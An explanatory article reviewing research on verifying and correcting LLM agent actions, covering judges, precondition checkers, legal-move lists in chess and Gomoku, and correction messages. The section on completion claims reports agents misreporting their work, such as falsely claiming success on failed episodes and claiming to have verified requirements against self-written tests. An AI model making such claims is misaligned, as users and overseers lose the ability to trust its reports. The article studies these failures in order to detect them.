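Even the best of these models went wrong about one time in five. The snapshots are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work. The judge also disagreed with human labels about a quarter of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

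A harness can catch many of these cases without a judge by comparing the observations before and after each action. If they are identical, it can send the model a message that nothing visible has changed. This sometimes causes false alarms, for example when a page is slow to load or the agent was only waiting.

Even in snapshots where the environment had clearly reported earlier errors, GPT-4o hallucinated 31.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.5%.

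### Claims that the task is done

The claim that matters most to the user is usually the final one, that the task is complete. In *RUIBench* (2026), which covers coding agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own. The agents made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again, though they often already had enough evidence to recognise the failure. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

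In other robot experiments, agents falsely claimed success much less often. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), they did so in 3 of 20, 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 failed attempts, depending on the configuration. These rates may be lower partly because some attempts ran out of budget before the agent could claim anything.

Asking the agent to verify its own work doesn't prevent inaccurate claims if the agent also chooses the test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports 45 failed tasks, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent said it had verified every requirement. The harness hadn't given the agents the real acceptance test, so they had written their own.

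An agent can also report a step accurately but be wrong about its result. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The default had changed, but the user interface still requested 100 results. Running the search would have exposed the problem, but checking the edited file would only have confirmed the edit.

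A better method is to treat the agent's claim that it has finished as unconfirmed and check the work itself. In an example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill in 21 cities in a spreadsheet but declared the task finished after 8. The check read the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were filled in. In *StateAct* (2026), a second model does the checking. It has access to the task and the machine but not to the agent's messages, so the agent's account can't influence its judgment. It also rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made.

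Some actions take a while to have an effect, so the harness in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) waits up to 30 seconds for the environment's state to match the agent's report. If it still doesn't match, the harness runs the agent again for up to three cycles.

### Whether a corrected belief leads to a better action

What an agent writes about its situation affects what it does next. Many agents use a format called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought about its next step before each action. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) swapped different thoughts into one step of an ALFWorld task and found that incorrect thoughts made inappropriate actions more likely. In another case, an agent had found some lead but not picked it up. It wrote "Now that I have lead" and left for the foundry without it.

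ReflAct changes the instruction so that the model first reflects on its current state in relation to the goal. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 85.1% with ReAct to 93.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 29.1% to 60.5%. Actions that led to an error reply such as "Nothing happens" also became less common. In one run, an agent got that reply when it tried to cool a lettuce. It wrote that it had to be at the fridge, went there and succeeded.

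When Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B state only its situation or only its goal, it did worse than with ReAct. The benefit seems to come from working out what the situation means for the goal.

ReflAct has no checker, so the restated situation can be false. In one of the worked examples in its prompt, the agent pours blue paint into a glass cup and then writes that it is holding the cup, though it never picked it up. A claim checker would find no pick-up action in the log. Combining the two methods seems promising. The model would restate its situation in a fixed format, and a program would correct the restatement before the model acts.

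An agent can describe its environment correctly and still choose a bad action, especially when it should stop. In HEAL, a model told to pick up a cat correctly wrote that there was no cat, then set a goal of picking up a pair of trousers. When the scene was unrelated to the task and the output contained no invented objects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused or left the plan empty 66% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B only 19%. The other outputs were plans for tasks that the scene made impossible, such as a plan to turn on a shower because there was no washing machine.

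A correction message can tell the model that it may report a task as impossible, but the model may not do so. The agents in MIRAGE-Bench could report a problem or message the user, but when one task asked for a list sorted by a nonexistent column, "Company eye", GPT-4o selected "Company" instead. Across the snapshots with unachievable goals, GPT-4o hallucinated 59.3% of the time.

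## Using a language model as the checker

Writing rules for every action takes work, and many environments don't have them. Builders often use a language model, called the judge, to check actions instead. The judge takes a proposed action or plan as input and outputs whether it is valid and, if not, what is wrong with it. The judge may be the same model that made the proposal. It isn't sound, because it sometimes accepts invalid plans. How often it does so has changed a lot since 2023.

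### GPT-4 judging its own plans

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (October 2023). GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate GPT-4 call judged it. If the judge rejected the plan, its explanation went into the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, VAL judged the plans instead.

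| Who checked the plans | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nobody (one attempt) | 40 of 100 |
| GPT-4 | 55 of 100 |
| VAL | 88 of 100 |

Some of the gain from 40 to 55 may come from having more attempts. The judge accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones (84%). The 84% figure overstates how readily GPT-4 accepts an arbitrary invalid plan, because the loop stops as soon as the judge accepts a plan, so the invalid final plans are mostly ones it failed to catch. But the user gets the final plans, and 41% of those the judge approved were invalid.

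*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) avoids this selection effect by having GPT-4 judge a fixed set of plans. GPT-4 accepted 19% of the invalid Blocksworld plans and rejected 15% of the valid ones.

GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often because it wrongly treated two points as connected. With GPT-4 as the checker, the loop discarded correct answers and went on to worse ones, and success fell from 16% with a single attempt to 2%.

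Stechly and colleagues also scored three parts of the judge's answer separately: whether the plan is valid, what type of fault it has, and exactly which preconditions or goals are unmet. These are the results for 100 Blocksworld plans of each kind:

| Kind of plan | Correct verdict | Correct type of fault | Correct critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action can't run | 70% | 63% | 8% |
| All actions run, but the goal isn't reached | 98% | 12% | 12% |

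GPT-4 also judged 40 inexecutable plans that it had written itself. It rejected 25 of them, but none of its critiques was correct. A builder could use such a judge's verdict but should be wary of copying its explanation into the correction message. If the explanation names a precondition that a program can probe, the program can test the claim first. A later section describes agents that do this.

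### Better prompts and reasoning models

Having GPT-4 reason step by step before its verdict helped on some problems. In the Game of 24, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers, this raised its accuracy as a judge from 87% to 99% and the loop's success rate from 3% to 32%. In Blocksworld, accuracy rose only from 72% to 78%, and the loop's success rate did not improve.

More specific instructions worked much better. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) put the PDDL rules in the prompt and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge its own plans. For each action, the model had to copy out the preconditions, check whether they held and write down the resulting state. This is the procedure a planning validator follows.

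On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised success from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% when the judge voted five times on each plan. Success was 91.5% with VAL as the checker. The gap was wider on problems with up to seven blocks, where self-critique reached 79.5% and VAL 92.7%. In most of its remaining errors, the judge accepted an invalid plan.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt and tested the model on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The model solved about 56% of them on its first attempt in every condition.

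| What the judge's prompt contained | Solved after up to ten rounds of critique |
|---|---|
| The rules and the three steps for each action | 79.5% |
| The three steps, without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only a general request to verify the plan | 57.5% |

Self-critique was almost useless with the general request. This may explain much of the difference from the 2023 result, since Valmeekam and colleagues gave their judge the rules but didn't specify how to check. With the full prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved by more than 20 points, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

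Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, need less help. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o as judges of plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time, even on a low reasoning setting, and GPT-4o was right 80.37% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 accepted about 0.5% of the invalid plans. GPT-4o accepted about 3% of them but rejected 32% of the valid ones. The study didn't test whether the models could explain why a plan was invalid, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5's critiques are better than GPT-4's were.

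Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal model, which a conventional program then checked. This made the verdicts worse. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 95.89%, even excluding the 6.87% of plans whose translations couldn't be processed. The checking program was reliable, but the language model's translations could contain errors. For short plans with clear rules, a builder without a hand-written formal model may do better to ask a strong reasoning model directly.

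Even a judge this accurate can let many bad plans through if the planner is weak. Let *v* be the share of proposed plans that are valid, *t* the share of valid plans the judge accepts and *f* the share of invalid plans it accepts. The share of accepted plans that are invalid is then

$$\frac{(1 - v)f}{(1 - v)f + vt}$$

With GPT-5's rates, this is about 0.5% when half of the proposed plans are valid. It rises to about 8% when only 5% are valid, because the judge sees many more invalid plans for each valid one. The real figure would probably be higher, since problems that are hard to plan for tend to be hard to judge. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a sound checker avoids this problem no matter how often the language model proposes invalid plans.

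### Judging an agent partway through a task

Judging a written plan is easier for a language model than judging an agent's actions, because the prompt for a plan contains the initial state and every action. When judging an agent, the model often has to work out the current state from a long history.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) added a judge to agents working on planning tasks where one invalid action ended the attempt. The judge was a separate call to the same model and read the same history as the agent. It reviewed every action before it was executed, and each rejection used up part of the agent's budget.

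The judge prevented almost no invalid actions. The share of attempts at solvable tasks that ended in an invalid action fell only from 67% to 66%, while the share of attempts that ran out of budget rose from 0.6% to 15%. None of the four models solved more tasks with the judge, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40% to 35%.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that the judge couldn't query the state. The agents rarely queried it either, and only about 7% of their actions followed a fresh look at it. If the agent had a wrong belief about the state, the judge usually had no new evidence against it. The harness could address this by querying the state and putting the result in the judge's prompt. The models were also older and lacked extended reasoning, so a reasoning model might track the state better from the history alone.

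Interpreting the result of an action can also be difficult. In *As Expected?* (2026), an agent writes down what it expects an action to do, and a judge compares this with what the agent then observes. On 300 hand-labelled cases, Qwen3.6-Flash was right in 87% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, which required it to interpret changes in objects' states or relations. Guessing would be right about half the time.

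### Finding the step where the error began

It helps to know which step to go back to when correcting a failed run. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models could find that step. Each model reads a whole run, decides whether it went wrong and, if so, names the step. The benchmark has 693 recorded runs, or trajectories, from seven agent systems, and 443 of them end in a wrong answer. For each of these 443, human annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer.

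| Judge | Named the right step, all errors | Named the right step, tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19.0% | 7.8% |
| Random guess | 8.7% | 7.2% |

Tool-use errors, such as a wrong argument or a missing call, most closely resemble the invalid actions a checker looks for. On average, the five proprietary models found the right step for only 11.6% of these errors, and GPT-5 did worse than chance. A program that can look up the environment's state has a large advantage in catching them.

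Ordinary runs are probably easier to check than these, because the benchmark excludes every run on which four judge models agreed, and all four were among the 13 models later tested. Human annotators initially agreed on the step where the error began only 77.9% of the time, so some errors don't have one obvious origin. The tested models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

When GPT-5 received the steps one at a time and had to decide after each whether an error had occurred, it found the right step 42.7% of the time instead of 32.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. Average accuracy across three models fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of eleven or more. Both results favour checking steps as they happen over examining a long run afterwards.

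### When intervening does more harm than good

Even when a judge predicts failures well, acting on its warnings can lower task success, because a warning may disrupt a run that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple condition for when intervening helps.

Let *p* be the probability that a run fails without intervention. With interventions switched on, a share *r* of those failing runs succeeds, and a share *d* of the runs that would have succeeded fails. The success rate without intervention is 1 − *p*. With it, the rate is

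$$p\,r + (1 - p)(1 - d)$$

Subtracting 1 − *p* gives the change in the success rate:

$$p\,r - (1 - p)\,d$$

Intervening therefore helps only if *p·r* exceeds (1 − *p*)*·d*, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{d}{r + d}$$

Suppose 30% of runs fail, and intervening rescues 20% of those but makes 10% of the others fail. It gains 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and loses 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the success rate falls by one percentage point. At these rates, intervening helps only if more than a third of runs would otherwise fail, so it is more likely to hurt an agent that already does well.

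Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict from a partial run whether the agent would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or kept the action and added a warning. Each method had two versions, one using the model's raw probabilities and one using statistically corrected probabilities.

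They tried these on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No intervention | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
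| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No variant beat the unaided agent on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost more than 25 points on both. The small gains were on ALFWorld, where these agents nearly always failed. The GAIA figures come from only 30 tasks, but MiniMax's losses are far too large to be noise.

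Nearly all the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. After a rollback, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and searched for another, which triggered more interventions. Using the judge's predictions to decide when to intervene worked only slightly better than intervening at random. With Qwen, the success rate was 51% when the judge chose the steps, 49% with the same number of interventions at random steps, and 57% with no interventions.

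Frequent checking also causes more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 54% of good 15-step runs at least once.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate *p*, *r* and *d* before switching on interventions. Their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen gave *p* ≈ 0.89, *r* ≈ 0.12 and *d* ≈ 0.56. Since *p* was above the threshold of 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 0.82, the pilot correctly predicted a gain. But the unaided agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in a typical run, which is very little data for estimating *d*.

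Chance also affects these estimates, since an agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time with no intervention. On HotpotQA, Qwen solved 57% of tasks in one run, and a perfect choice between two runs would have solved 68%. If both runs were unaided, about 11% of tasks failed in the first and succeeded in the second, and about as many would be expected to change the other way. An intervention with no effect would then appear to have *r* ≈ 0.26 and *d* ≈ 0.19. These apparent rescues and losses cancel out on average, but in a small pilot they can easily hide the true effect. A pilot should therefore also run the unaided agent twice, to measure how many outcomes change by chance.

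These results don't carry over directly to precondition checks. The basic warning predicted failure without naming a fault, whereas a precondition checker interrupts only when it finds a specific false fact. If the checker is right, the blocked action would have failed anyway, so I expect *d* to be much lower. It still needs measuring, because false alarms and distracting messages can spoil good runs there too. Adding detail to the warnings didn't reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation, Qwen's success with warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

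### What a judge can check that a program cannot

A judge that reads the task can flag a valid action that doesn't serve the goal, such as putting the apple from the kitchen example in a drawer. It can also check whether a message answers the question it replies to, or whether a code change does what the user meant, without anyone writing a rule for each case.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measured how a judge's performance depends on the type of failure. As the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 54.8% of failures overall, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. It caught every case where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases where the agent had received corrupted information.

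Simple programs did well where the answer could be computed. One check used the tool results an agent had received to recalculate the total it reported. This caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Also checking that the agent had made every required call raised the detection rate to 96%.

It makes sense to have a program check facts before every action and a judge check the goal at a few points, such as before an irreversible action or when the agent reports that it has finished. A judge can also choose between finished runs without interrupting them. On HotpotQA, a perfect choice between two runs would have raised Qwen's success rate by 11 percentage points, while rollbacks triggered by perfect failure prediction would have raised it by 7.7. Choosing between runs requires more than one attempt, which a coding agent can make by working on two copies of a repository,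 but a robot usually gets only one.

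## Listing or filtering legal actions instead of correcting illegal ones

Before building a correction loop, it's worth asking whether the harness can prevent the invalid action in the first place. Games are a good place to compare the options, because their rules settle exactly which moves are legal. At the start of a chess game, for example, White has 20 legal moves. The harness can use this information in three ways:

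- **Action list:** it puts the legal moves in the prompt, and the model writes one of them.
- **Action filter:** code generates legal candidates, and the model only ranks or scores them.
- **Check and retry:** the model writes any move it likes, and the harness asks again if the move is illegal.

A model given a list of legal actions can still write an action that isn't on it, whereas a filter lets an illegal action through only if the code that generates the candidates is wrong.

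### Putting the legal moves in the prompt

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had language models play chess against each other. Some models played both with and without a list of legal moves. A model that wrote an illegal or unreadable move could retry five times before it forfeited the game. The table gives illegal moves as a share of all attempts, including retries. The ratings work much like ordinary chess ratings, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the available game points on average.

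| Model | Illegal, with list | Illegal, without | Rating, with list | Rating, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 0.3% | 8.7% | 1830 | 1743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% | 9.2% | 1819 | 1616 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 0.2% | 30.7% | 1776 | 1472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.6% | 18.4% | 1686 | 1623 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 40.8% | 1553 | 1482 |

The list cut the rate of illegal moves by more than 90% for all five models. Their ratings also rose, but only the gain for Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model that Liu and colleagues trained on chess, is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

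Some models can't use a list of legal moves reliably. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small coding model, made illegal moves in 43.5% of its attempts even with the list. A list also does little to prevent output the harness can't parse, which made up 31.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts with the list and 38.5% without it.

Listing the legal moves can lead a model to choose worse ones. Liu and colleagues gave models the same 1,000 positions with and without the list, and counted how often they chose one of the three best moves according to Stockfish, a leading chess program. GPT-4.1 did so 29.3% of the time without the list and 25.9% with it, even though 28% of its moves without the list were illegal. The rate for o3 also fell slightly, from 62.0% to 58.7%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 18.2% to 26.1% and DeepSeek-R1 from 23.7% to 32.7%.

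One possible reason for the losses is that some models reason less when they have a list. In one position, Qwen3-235B immediately answered with a pawn move from the list. Without the list, it compared several candidates and chose a better move with its bishop. This is only one example, but it suggests that a harness with an action list should still ask the model to analyse the position before choosing.

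It also matters how the model gets the list. In Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, models play against an opponent that moves at random, and they have to call a tool to see the board or the legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues tried putting this information directly in the prompt. A score of 50% means as many wins as losses:

| What the prompt contains | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
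|---|---|---|
| Neither (both available through tools) | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| The legal moves | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| The legal moves and the board | 71.7% | 96.7% |

Both models did better when they had fewer tools to call, though each score comes from only 30 games. Every extra call is another chance for the model to write something the harness can't parse. In a comparison that used a fuller board notation, removing all access to the legal moves lowered Grok's score from 63.3% to 36.7% and o4-mini's from 95.0% to 86.7%.

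### How often models recover from an illegal move

Even with retries, many games end because a model can't produce a legal move. In ChessArena, this ended 31.1% of all 1,218 games, while checkmate ended 25.2%. Kolasani and colleagues allowed three attempts at each step. On average, models without extended reasoning lost 71.9% of their games because they failed to give a valid response, and reasoning models lost 24.4% this way, though the strongest model, o3, lost none.

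These failures include unreadable output as well as illegal moves. Across a larger set of models, Kolasani and colleagues counted about 123 unreadable responses and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Models sometimes chose an illegal move even right after fetching the list of legal ones.

Lost games don't reveal how often the attempt after an illegal move is legal. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, come closer by reporting both illegal moves and the games lost through them. Their harness listed the legal moves every turn, and a model lost if it made ten illegal moves in a row. These are the chess results for some of the models:

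| Model | Illegal moves per 100 turns | Games lost through illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.5 | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.2 | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0% |

Qwen made more illegal moves than GPT-4o mini but lost far fewer games because of them, so it must have recovered more often. GPT-4o mini seems to have got stuck in particular positions, since it made ten illegal attempts in a row in more than a third of its games. If each attempt had independently had a 17% chance of being illegal, that would have happened about twice in 100 million turns.

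An average error rate can make retries look much more effective than they are. When a model gets stuck, the harness needs a fallback, such as letting code pick a legal move.

### Letting code generate the candidates

In *LLM-Gomoku* (Wang, 2025), DeepSeek-V2.5 often chose occupied squares when playing Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Retrying and listing the illegal squares in the prompt both helped early in the game, but as the board filled up, both failed and the program got into endless loops. The list of illegal squares grows with every move, so a list of free squares might have worked better late in the game.

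Wang's solution was to filter out occupied squares. The model suggests a square, and code collects that square and its neighbours and discards the occupied ones. If none are left, the code searches one ring further out. The model then scores each remaining square, and the code plays the highest-scoring one.

This stopped the illegal moves, and games ran to the end. But human players still rated the play "Poor", and the system survived an average of seven moves against a strong Gomoku program, the same as without the filter. The test included only eight games against the program. Scoring every candidate separately was also slow, taking 150 seconds per move, or 28 seconds once the model calls ran in parallel.

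### Having a model write the legality test

Both filters and checkers need code that implements the rules of each new game. In *AutoHarness*, a Google DeepMind paper, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write this code. They were responding to a chess competition in which illegal moves accounted for 78% of that model's losses.

For each game, the model writes two Python functions. `propose_action` takes the text of the board and returns a move. `is_legal_action` takes the board and a move and returns whether the move is legal. Lou and colleagues removed any list of available moves from the board text so the code couldn't copy it.

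The first version of the code usually has errors, so a search improves it over many iterations:

1. The code plays the game in ten parallel copies for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops if the game rejects a move or the code crashes.
2. The harness samples up to five failed steps and combines their error messages.
3. The model reads the code, the failed positions and the errors, and writes a new version.
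4. The search adds the new version to a tree of earlier ones and scores it by the share of its moves that were legal.
5. The search chooses a version to refine next. It stops when a version reaches 100% or time runs out.

The search uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to refine next. It draws a random plausible score for each version, based on the results so far, and picks the one with the highest score. Good versions get refined most often, but versions with little testing are sometimes picked too. This helps when the best version so far has a flaw that small edits can't fix.

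If `is_legal_action` accepted a move that the game rejected, the model revises both `is_legal_action` and `propose_action`. If `is_legal_action` correctly rejected the move, only `propose_action` needs revising.

Neither rule covers a legality test that is too strict. In chess, a test that always rejected castling could still score 100%, as long as `propose_action` never proposed castling. The same test would block good moves when a language model was playing. Anyone who uses this method should therefore also run the legality test on moves known to be legal.

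Lou and colleagues describe three ways to use the finished code:

| Variant | What the code does | What the model does during play |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Generates a set of legal moves | Ranks them |
| Verifier | Tests each move and adds a warning to the prompt if it is illegal | Proposes moves until one passes |
| Policy | Chooses the move | Nothing |

Most of the experiments use the verifier, a check-and-retry loop in which a model wrote the checker. The search produced code for 145 one-player and two-player text games, and in new test runs this code made only legal moves in every game. Lou and colleagues then used 32 of the games to compare agents. The search took 14.5 iterations on average for these 32 games, and fewer than 10 for 19 of them. Standard chess took 64 iterations but a longer version took only 16, so luck probably plays a large part.

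The verifier was slightly less reliable in actual play, where the language model proposed the moves. Between 96.6% and 100% of moves were legal in each of 16 one-player games. The code may have accepted illegal moves of a kind it had never tried itself. The share of legal moves still rose greatly in the games where Gemini 2.5 Flash had struggled, for example from 68.0% to 98.3% in a peg-jumping puzzle.

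Preventing illegal moves also led to more wins. In 16 two-player games, with 40 matches of each, Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without the verifier. In the one-player games, its average reward was 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone.

Only Flash had the verifier, so these results don't show that it chooses better moves than Pro. With the same verifier, Pro might well have won. Lou and colleagues also didn't compare the verifier with passing the game's error message back to the model, which would need no generated code.

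In the policy variant, the search also rewarded good play and took 89.4 iterations on average. On the 16 one-player games, the resulting programs had an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. The programs cost almost nothing to run, whereas testing GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640.

The policy's lead depends on the peg-jumping puzzle, where it scored 1.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.429. Without that puzzle, GPT-5.2 would be slightly ahead. The puzzle was also the only game in which GPT-5.2 still made many illegal moves (22%) at the high setting. At that setting, all its moves were legal in 14 of the 16 games, compared with 8 of 16 when it didn't reason. Preventing illegal moves therefore probably matters less for strong reasoning models, though they can still make many illegal moves in some games.

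### Where lists and filters stop working

Many agents have too many possible actions to list. A coding agent can type any string into a shell, and a web agent can write any message. Lou and colleagues left out nine games for this reason, including Mafia, where players make their moves in free text.

The number of possible actions also grows quickly when each action combines several choices. In the board game Diplomacy, each player gives orders to several units at once. With ten units and eight possible orders for each, there are more than a billion combinations but only 80 individual orders. A harness can list the individual orders and then check the combination. Similarly, a coding agent's harness can list the files in the working directory, so the model doesn't have to guess their names, and use a checker for the rest of the command.

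Listing the legal actions narrows the model's next choice, but even with a short list, the model has to plan ahead by working out where each action leads. Yao and colleagues compared o1's accuracy across ten planning domains and found that it fell more sharply with the total number of state and action combinations than with the average number of legal actions per step.

Code can't list the legal actions if it lacks the facts that determine them. For example, the default board in LLM CHESS shows where the pieces are but not whether the king has already moved, so code that reads only this board can't determine whether castling is legal.

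If the harness has access to information the agent lacks, the list of legal actions can reveal it. For example, if a household game lists "take apple 1 from fridge 1" before the agent has opened the fridge, the list reveals where the apple is. That's helpful in a real assistant, but in a benchmark that tests searching, it removes the need to search. The harness can avoid this by listing only actions that involve objects the agent has already seen.

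The most basic limit is that a legal action can still be a bad one. Liu and colleagues included a player that picked legal moves at random, and its rating of 1524 was higher than the 1483 Qwen3-235B got with the legal moves listed. In the test on single positions, the list raised the small model Qwen3-8B's share of legal moves from 9.8% to 96.2%, but only 13.4% of its moves were among the three best, compared with 14.8% for the random player.

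## What the correction message should say

Once the checker has rejected an action, the harness has to decide how much to tell the model. In the Blocksworld example, the model proposed to pick up B while A was on top of it. The correction message could have any of four levels of detail:

| Level of detail | Correction message |
|---|---|
| Bare failure | "That action failed." |
| Failed action | "You cannot pick up B." |
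| Cause | "You cannot pick up B because B is not clear." |
| Cause and alternatives | "You cannot pick up B because B is not clear. You can unstack A from B or pick up C." |

Naming the failed action shows where a ten-step plan went wrong, but it adds nothing if the model proposed only one action. A precondition checker already has the cause of the failure, which is the content of *H*. Finding the alternatives takes a little more work, but the harness can do it by running every possible action through the checker. With three blocks, there are 18 possible actions, and only two are legal now.

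It seems obvious that more detail should help, but some studies find large gains from it and others find almost none.

### Early tests in simulated houses and on a robot

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) compared the first three levels on 100 household tasks in seven scenes of the VirtualHome simulator. A language model wrote each plan one step at a time, and a second model matched each step to the closest action in the simulator. If a precondition was false, the harness added a correction message and prompted the model for another step. In the resampling condition, the harness instead tried the model's other top-ranked actions and ended the plan if none could run.

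| After a failed step | Executable plans | Rated correct | Corrections per plan | Corrections that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 76.4% | 38.9% | 7.67 | 4% |
| "Task Failed" | 97.6% | 41.1% | 1.08 | 26% |
| Failed action | 97.9% | 42.2% | 0.93 | 33% |
| Cause | 98.3% | 42.6% | 0.72 | 42% |
| Cause, with three worked examples | 98.6% | 47.0% | 0.89 | 64% |

The bare message "Task Failed" produced nearly all of the gain in executability, and more detailed messages added less than three points. The last column, calculated from Raman and colleagues' counts of resolved and unresolved errors, shows a larger difference. Plans got past the failed step before the next error after 26% of the bare messages and 42% of those that gave the cause. The comparison is rough because plans in different conditions ran into different errors, and one persistent error could count several times.

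The evidence on correctness is much weaker. Human raters judged whether each plan, up to the last step that could run, would accomplish the task. The published percentages are consistent with 270 ratings per condition. If that is the number, the "Task Failed" message and the message giving the cause differ by only four ratings. Even the gain from adding worked examples, which showed errors from other tasks and how to fix them, could be due to chance.

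The planning models were early ones from OpenAI's davinci line, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. The models also didn't know which actions the simulator offered or what preconditions those actions had, and could learn this only from correction messages.

Raman and colleagues also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, using six tasks in two scenes. Nine of the 12 plans were executable when the message was bare or named the failed action, and all 12 were when it gave the cause. The share of ratings that called a plan correct rose from 18% with the bare message to 32% with the cause, and to 45% with worked examples. These results are only suggestive, because there were just 12 plans and the raters barely agreed with each other. But it makes sense that the cause helped. The robot had only one arm, and in one task it had to stand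 up before it could walk, which a model couldn't guess from general knowledge about houses.

### Naming the alternatives in a text game

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) found a much larger effect. They used TextWorld to generate 50 small text games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the harness ran the plan from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model got a message and could try again, up to a total of four model calls.

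In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The original error message was only "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" (commands are numbered from zero). The most detailed message also included the failed command and 12 commands that were legal at that point, including "take spork from type 4 chest". The model's next plan used that command and won the game.

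| Message after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Position and failed command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Position, failed command and legal commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in JSON | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

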